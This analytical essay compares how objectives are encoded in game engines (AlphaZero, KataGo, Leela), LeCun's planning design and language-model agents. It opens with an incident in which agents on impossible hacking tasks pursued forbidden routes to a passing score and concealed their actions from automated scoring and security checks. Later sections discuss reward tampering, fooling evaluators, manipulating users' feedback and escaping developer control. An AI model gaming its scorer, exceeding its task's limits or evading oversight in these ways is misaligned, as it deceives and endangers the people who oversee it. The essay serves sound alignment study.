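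The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, although their instructions ruled these out. They soon worked out what answer the scorer expected, but they had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also examine how they had obtained the answer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answer alone.

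The agents therefore acted on a false prediction about the scorer. The scorer ran only after an agent submitted its answer, so it couldn't correct the prediction while the agent worked. AlphaZero's simulator prevents this mistake for finished games in the search tree.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task and then continued with it, so a misunderstanding of the instructions doesn't explain this behaviour. They sometimes justified continuing on the grounds that the task was impossible and other agents were taking part. Earlier training may have rewarded passing scores and so instilled an aim of obtaining them, or the agents may have had a general habit of persisting with any assigned task. Messages from other agents may also have acted as new instructions.

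Some of the evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that each agent aimed to maximize its own score. Several agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. Many of them had already concluded that they were unlikely to pass, so they often gave up little, but one still had a large budget left when the others persuaded it to go ahead. One researcher told the investigators that training had included collaboration with other agents in some cases, which might explain some of this behaviour.

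The incident doesn't show whether the agents were reward optimizers in Turner's sense, because agents given impossible tasks never had to choose between taking a reward they hadn't earned and completing a task for no reward. A better test would give the same model solvable tasks and credibly tell some copies that nobody would score their work. A model that aims at scores should then lose interest in the scorer and put less effort into the task, while a model that aims at completing tasks should solve them anyway. Wijk and colleagues couldn't have run this test on the main model involved because they couldn't query it.

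The incident is strong evidence of a behavioural objective that OpenAI did not intend, but much weaker evidence of a particular objective in the weights, because the investigation didn't cover how training produced the behaviour. For the same reason, the incident can't show scheming. Most of the concealment the investigators found was meant to get past automated scoring and security checks. They found only rare, weak signs of reasoning about hiding from people, but caution that their scans could have missed stronger cases.

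### Other differences between AlphaZero and language models

Nobody has reported scheming in AlphaZero, which has a hard-coded search, whereas some language-model agents without such a search have pursued aims that their developers didn't intend. This doesn't establish that the search explains the difference, because AlphaZero also differs from these agents in at least three other ways.

Language models learn from human writing, whereas AlphaZero learns only from its own games. Human writing is full of people pursuing goals, breaking rules and deceiving each other. A network that predicts such text well has to represent these behaviors to some extent, and it may reproduce them when it acts.

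Language models can also have a good deal of information about their own training, which Hubinger and colleagues' conditions for deceptive alignment require. AlphaZero's network receives only a description of the game, which contains nothing about weights, updates or the difference between a training game and a match. A language model's training data may describe reinforcement learning, and its instructions may reveal that it is being tested. The ExploitGym agents discussed their scorer at length.

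The environment also differs. AlphaZero can only make legal moves, and no chess move changes the code that recognizes checkmate, so even a version that aimed at a high score for its own sake would have to win to get it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident could run programs, reach the internet and communicate with each other, so they could get a passing score without an honest solution.

| System | Hard-coded search | Training data from people | Information about its own training | Environment |
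|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes | None | None | Board game |
| DRC | No | None | None | Sokoban |
| Schultz and colleagues' network, internal search | No | Game records only | None | Board games |
| AlphaProof | Yes | Code and mathematics | Little or none in its input | Lean |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym agents | None reported | Broad human writing | Some | Computers and the internet |

Lacking a hard-coded search is not enough to make a system scheme. DRC and the network with internal search both plan without one, but neither has any apparent way to learn that it is in training or to interfere with its score. AlphaZero would be in the same position if its programmers removed the search and let the policy network choose the moves. AlphaProof's training data is closer to a language model's, but its environment still lets it do little except propose proof steps.

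The table lacks an informative case, a language model with broad training and a hard-coded search that acts in an open environment. Such a search could make matters worse, because if the value estimates rated tampering with a scorer highly, a thorough search would be more likely to find a way to do it. A good version is also hard to build, because the search needs a value function, and Schultz and colleagues describe how to design one for general conversation as an open question.

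A direct test would train copies of one pretrained language model on the same tasks, in an isolated environment where the scorer has a harmless flaw. During training, one group of copies would choose actions through a hard-coded search, a second would act directly, and a third would act directly but learn from the actions that the search chose. The third group is needed to separate the effect of having a search from the effect of copying its results. After training, the researchers would turn off the search and compare how often each group planned to exploit the flaw. No such experiment appears to have been published.

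## Where the goal sits in different designs, and what can go wrong there

A system's objective can be in its code, in an output of its network, elsewhere in its weights, or partly in its instructions. Its location affects how people can change it and how it is likely to go wrong. The table compares four designs by what determines their choices after training.

| Design | What determines the choice | Where it comes from | Can people replace it without retraining? | Typical failure |
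|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a written reward function (the 2016 Stockfish is close to this) | A scoring rule applied to predicted outcomes | Programmers | Yes, by editing the rule | The rule omits something people care about, and the planner exploits the gap |
| Planner with a learned value function (AlphaZero, MuZero) | Value estimates and priors, plus true scores of finished games in AlphaZero | Training on results that programmers defined | Partly, by combining the network's outputs differently | The planner chooses something the network overrates |
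| Model-free policy (DRC, the CoinRun agent) | Action probabilities | Training | No, unless researchers can find and edit the right part of the network | The agent skilfully pursues something that only accompanied reward in training |
| Language-model agent | Token probabilities, given the instructions and the text so far | Training, and whoever wrote the instructions | The instructions can change, but the model's response to them comes from training | The agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it, such as a passing score |

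### Changing what a game engine prefers

Game engines show how replacement works in practice. AlphaZero ignores the margin of victory, but KataGo's search gives it some weight. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, defined the utility of a final margin of x points as

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / B)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, B is the width of the board, x₀ is the network's predicted margin at the start of the search, and c sets how much the margin matters. The arctangent flattens out away from x₀, so a few extra points change the value most when the margin is near x₀. KataGo's network predicts both the chance of winning and the margin, and the code combines these into the value that the search averages.

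Consider again the choice between a safe move that wins by one point 95% of the time and an ambitious one that wins by 30 points 80% of the time, with losses by the same margins. On a full-sized board, with x₀ = 0 and accurate predictions, the expected utilities are:

| Weight on the margin (c) | Safe move | Ambitious move | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in AlphaZero) | 0.90 | 0.60 | Safe |
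| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.79 | Safe |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | Ambitious |

The preference changes at a weight of about 0.85. Wu started training at 0.5 and later lowered the weight to 0.3, so KataGo would have played the safe move here at either weight. The margin matters mainly when two moves offer similar chances of winning.

Users can change these weights and keep the same network, either by editing the configuration file or by overriding its values when starting the program. KataGo's sample file, *gtp_example.cfg*, lists a factor of 1.0 for winning and losing, factors of 0.10 and 0.30 for two score terms, and a setting for how much of a win a draw is worth. But Wu also used the score term in KataGo's training games, so the policy network learned from searches that took the margin into account. Setting the score factors to zero removes the margin from the search's values but leaves its influence on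 the priors.

Leela offers a similar choice about draws. As Lc0 (2023) explains in a post about version 0.30, its network has predicted separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss since 2019. A single expected result could not support this setting, because an expected result of 0 might mean a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing. Suppose White can choose between two positions:

| Position | Win | Draw | Loss | Value if a draw counts 0 | Value if a draw counts −1 |
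|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 30% | 60% | 10% | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| Sharp | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0 | −0.10 |

In an Armageddon game, where a draw counts as a loss for White, a user can set Leela's draw score to −1. The search then selects the sharp position instead of the quiet one it would select in ordinary chess.

With Leela's contempt setting, the user instead enters the rating difference between the players, and the code adjusts the predicted chances of a win, draw and loss to fit it. A high setting against a weaker opponent makes Leela play more aggressively and, if it is high enough, take unsound risks. The setting changes the program's estimate of what will happen, not the value it assigns to each result. It might be hard to tell from the moves alone whether a program predicts mistakes by its opponent or assigns a lower value to draws.

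Neither setting changes the policy network, so its priors still favour moves that suited ordinary chess. Lc0 therefore recommends letting the search examine at least 10,000 positions when using contempt, whereas AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training. An earlier version of the draw setting, from 2020, had little effect on Leela's choice of openings. Lc0's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) also reports a bug in the code that had weakened contempt for networks with a naturally high draw rate.

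These changes work because the networks already predict the quantities that the new objectives need. If someone wanted Leela to finish the game with as many pawns as possible, none of its network's outputs would estimate that number. A programmer could count the pawns in each position the search reached, but that count would be a poor estimate of how many would remain at the end, and the priors would direct the search towards moves that win.

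### Retargeting a search that training produced

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed doing something similar inside trained networks, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the network's internal concept for the target they want, such as the user's intention, and the part of the network that searches. They would then rewire that part to search for plans that achieve the target.

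Wentworth assumes that the network has a concept that corresponds closely enough to the target, and that it has learned a general-purpose search that can accept different targets. He bases the second assumption on the argument by Hubinger and colleagues that training can produce mesa-optimizers. If both assumptions hold, researchers could set a mesa-optimizer's objective directly instead of hoping that training had produced the right one. They would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence. They might also have to repeat the procedure during training, before a partly formed search with the wrong target could cause trouble. He adds that a system without a retargetable search might be less dangerous anyway.

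A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that efficient search depends on knowledge specific to its goal. If someone retargeted Stockfish to maximize its number of pawns, its rules for recognizing winning moves and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help. Wentworth largely accepted that specialized systems would be faster at most tasks, but answered that they wouldn't be general AI, which he expects to pose most of the risk. Another commenter argued that the shortcuts in an efficient search are specific to its setting and goal. Wentworth replied that many of them depend on the environment but not on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance helps guide a search to any destination. Leela's contempt setting gives both objections some support, since the search has to examine many more positions when the priors come from a different objective, but it also shows that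 search can partly make up for unsuitable priors.

There is limited evidence that networks contain a retargetable search. Researchers have found look-ahead in Leela's network but no common standard by which it compares lines. In DRC, Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route by editing its plan, which is different from giving it a new destination. *Searching for Goals*, a blog post inspired by Wentworth's proposal, describes an attempt to find and change the goals of a small reinforcement-learning agent in a toy open-ended environment. Some of the agent's reflexes depended on a goal that the researchers could at least partly change, but they found no long-range reasoning that they could redirect.

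The concept may also be a poor target. *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, warns that a network's concepts for what people care about could be very fuzzy. A concept of kindness can work well enough on ordinary examples and still give strange results for plans unlike anything in the training data. A retargeted search would then optimize for those results as competently as it had pursued its old objective.

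### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

When the planner is hard-coded, researchers don't have to look for the search inside the network. Yann LeCun proposed such a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In slides for a 2023 talk, he called systems of this kind "Objective-Driven AI". They learn a model of the world and use it to plan actions that satisfy given objectives.

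The objective is in a cost module with two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost is a fixed function that measures how bad a situation is for the agent, much as pain or hunger does for an animal. The agent can apply it to the present situation or to one that its world model predicts. The critic learns to estimate the intrinsic cost further ahead. The planner looks for actions that keep the total low over the long run. The critic's role is close to that of AlphaZero's value network. The intrinsic cost is closer to the simulator's scoring of finished games, except that it applies throughout and its input may be an inaccurate prediction.

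LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent's behaviour cannot drift as it learns. People could then read and test this part of the system and keep it fixed while the agent goes on learning about the world, whereas a model-free policy has no comparable part. A separate module could adjust the cost for different tasks.

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that nobody knows what to put into the intrinsic cost. LeCun's suggestions include hunger, pain, curiosity and pleasure when people nearby are happy. A robot designed to avoid an empty battery has a reason to stop people from withholding power, and deceiving them may work. Removing hunger from the list wouldn't solve this, because almost any long-term goal gives an agent reasons to keep running and gain resources.

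The social terms are harder to write down than a battery level. To make the proposal concrete, Byrnes imagines people watching video from the robot's camera and rating each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby people are happy or in pain. Engineers train a network on these ratings, freeze its weights and install it in the cost module. Freezing the weights also makes the network's mistakes permanent. A robot might discover that films with odd visual textures receive better scores than the company of real people, and then spend its time watching them and resist attempts to switch the films off.

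The objective in this example is explicit only in a limited sense. Programmers know where the frozen network is and can read its output for any frame, but they cannot tell by inspecting it what it will reward in situations the raters never saw. The trainable critic adds a second source of error, because it has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the agent has carried out. Byrnes thinks a good intrinsic cost probably exists, since people have innate drives and are sometimes kind, but nobody has worked out how to write one.

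*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a published reply, accepts that the problem is unsolved, in humans as well as in AI. It suggests that agents should rely more on explicit scientific models than on intuitive guesses, and that people and AI systems should continually bring their models into agreement. The author describes these suggestions as responses to the problem rather than solutions.

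### Why a stronger search finds more errors

Byrnes says that a planner which considers many unusual plans seeks out the ones its critic wrongly rates as excellent. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner makes the same point about evaluators in general. An agent that aims for a high evaluation has a reason to find inputs that fool the evaluator, and a more capable agent is better at finding them. Turner concludes that designers should avoid building agents with this aim rather than try to build an evaluator that no plan can fool.

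A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an evaluator judges 9,999 out of every 10,000 plans correctly but rates the remaining one, which is harmful, above all the good ones. A planner draws plans at random and carries out the one with the highest rating:

| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

The evaluator is equally accurate in every row. Testing it on a few hundred random plans would probably reveal no errors, but a thorough search would almost certainly choose a plan that the evaluator misjudges.

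Hamrick and colleagues' experiments with MuZero fit this argument, because a search that tried every move and played the one with the highest value did worse than no search at all. More search made KataGo less vulnerable to the attacks on it, because the additional search went deeper into the game, where the capture eventually became obvious and the estimate improved. In the calculation above, by contrast, more search only adds plans and never checks them. The danger therefore depends on whether further search leads to a more reliable estimate. In chess it often does, because the game soon ends or material changes hands. When a planner considers a new financial scheme, further search may only produce more estimates from the same fallible critic.

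### Seizing the reward signal

Reward tampering means changing the reward by interfering with the process that produces it. It is different from exploiting a badly written rule. A cleaning robot that gets a point for each piece of trash it puts in a bin might empty the bin and start again, which exploits the rule. If it changed the score stored in the computer that counts the points, it would be tampering.

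Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable planner would be likely to do this. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to rate how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can hypothesize that its reward is the number on the box, or that its reward is whatever number the camera sees. Both hypotheses fit all its past experience equally well, just as red doors fit two objectives in the maze.

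The agent can test the hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose it normally receives 0.6 per step and expects to run for another 1,000 steps. Even if it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 5%, the test has an expected gain of about 0.05 · 0.4 · 1,000 = 20, and the agent loses at most one step's reward by trying it. If the test succeeds, the agent has a reason to keep the paper in place and prevent anyone from removing it. With enough ability, it might try to take control of anything that could threaten this arrangement.

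The argument assumes that the agent plans well to maximize future reward, considers the camera hypothesis, and has no strong built-in preference for the other hypothesis. It also assumes that the environment gives the agent some way to reach the camera. AlphaZero's environment doesn't, because no legal move alters the simulator.

Turner rejects the first assumption. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he says he spent thousands of hours on the wrong problems because he thought reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers. If an agent has never interfered with its reward in training, the reward has never strengthened a tendency to do so. This objection is good for a model-free policy but weaker for a planner like MuZero, which predicts the reward of actions it has not tried. If its model learned that the reward depends on the camera, its search could lead it to use the sheet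 of paper even if it had never succeeded that way before.

Such a planner would also consult its learned values, which may not favour tampering. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, compares this to a person whose present values lead them to avoid an addictive drug, even though it would be highly rewarding. People sometimes also take medication that makes alcohol or opioids less rewarding. Similarly, an agent might alter its reward function to stop training from changing its values. That would also be tampering, but the agent would be doing it to protect its values rather than to collect more reward.

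The details of a written objective also matter. If the cleaning robot's code scores predicted futures by how little trash the camera sees, covering the lens would earn a perfect score. Covering the lens gains nothing if the code instead scores the amount of trash in the predicted room. Changing the scoring program also gains nothing, as long as the planner scores all futures with its current program. A planner that instead predicts the program's later output can rate a plan more highly because it changes the program. Scoring the predicted room works only if the world model represents trash correctly, and engineers must still specify in the code which part of the model represents it.

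### The debate over the "Era of Experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describe a return to agents that learn mainly by acting. These agents would learn over long periods and depend less on human data than language models do. Their rewards would come from measurable signals in the world, such as profits, exam results, energy consumption or health data.

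A single fixed signal would not produce an assistant that people can direct to many tasks, so Silver and Sutton suggest a flexible reward. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with its user and environment and output the reward. If a user asked to become fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system would also use the user's reports of how satisfied they were to correct the reward function. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimization on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals at the lower level.

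In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver applied the idea to the story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips. He said that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would notice that people were becoming distressed and adjust its reward before things went too far. He also said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the approach needed an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably come from agents of this kind, but he expects their reward scheme to fail. If the reward depends on steps counted by a wristband, the agent can attach the wristband to a paint shaker. If it depends on the user's satisfaction, the agent can pressure or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction. The second level, which chooses the reward function, doesn't solve this problem. In Byrnes's example, this means setting 100 weights. If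 every combination of weights would lead a powerful agent to do something dangerous, a better method for choosing among them won't help.

He supports this with examples but doesn't prove that every combination is bad. The objection is also stronger for more capable agents. A weak agent that shook the wristband would only be a nuisance, and the user's complaint would correct it, as Silver expects, but an agent that could foresee the complaint might prevent it.

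Byrnes thinks this explains why the approach could look successful for years. When an agent misbehaves, its developers switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. This works as long as the agent can't anticipate it. A sufficiently good planner with an unwanted goal would treat the developers' intervention as an obstacle and might behave well until they could no longer stop it. By then, the developers would have built a series of impressive and profitable systems and seen little warning of the problem.

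The learned value function causes a separate problem even if the reward is right, because the reward corrects the function's estimate of a plan only after the agent has carried out the plan. If the agent's plan was to copy itself to computers outside its developers' control, the correction comes too late.

Giving agents only short-term rewards would reduce the danger, because an agent rewarded only for what happens in the next hour gains little from a long effort to escape control. Byrnes points to MONA, a method from another DeepMind group, which limits agents' ability to carry out long plans that people don't understand. But such plans are one of the main benefits Silver and Sutton expect, and Byrnes suspects that general AI will need long-term goals.

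Byrnes doesn't extend the whole argument to today's language models. These models learn much of their behaviour by imitating people, so he accepts their apparent kindness as some evidence of how they will act, with exceptions such as unusual inputs and heavy reinforcement learning. An agent that learned mainly from experience would observe human kindness without necessarily imitating it. In *Foom & Doom 2*, also from 2025, he adds that such an agent's rewards are written in code, whereas people can instruct a language model in ordinary language and rely on it to understand what they mean.

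One commenter on Byrnes's response suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking to build highly capable agents, and so would develop the tools for safer agents along with the capabilities. Byrnes replied that developers can probably train current models not to cheat or lie flagrantly, because they can detect and penalize such behaviour. He expects this to stop working when reinforcement learning plays a much larger role. A useful first test of the agents that Silver and Sutton describe would be to give an agent a way to influence its user's satisfaction reports that it had never encountered in training, and check whether it used it when serving the user honestly would bring less reward.
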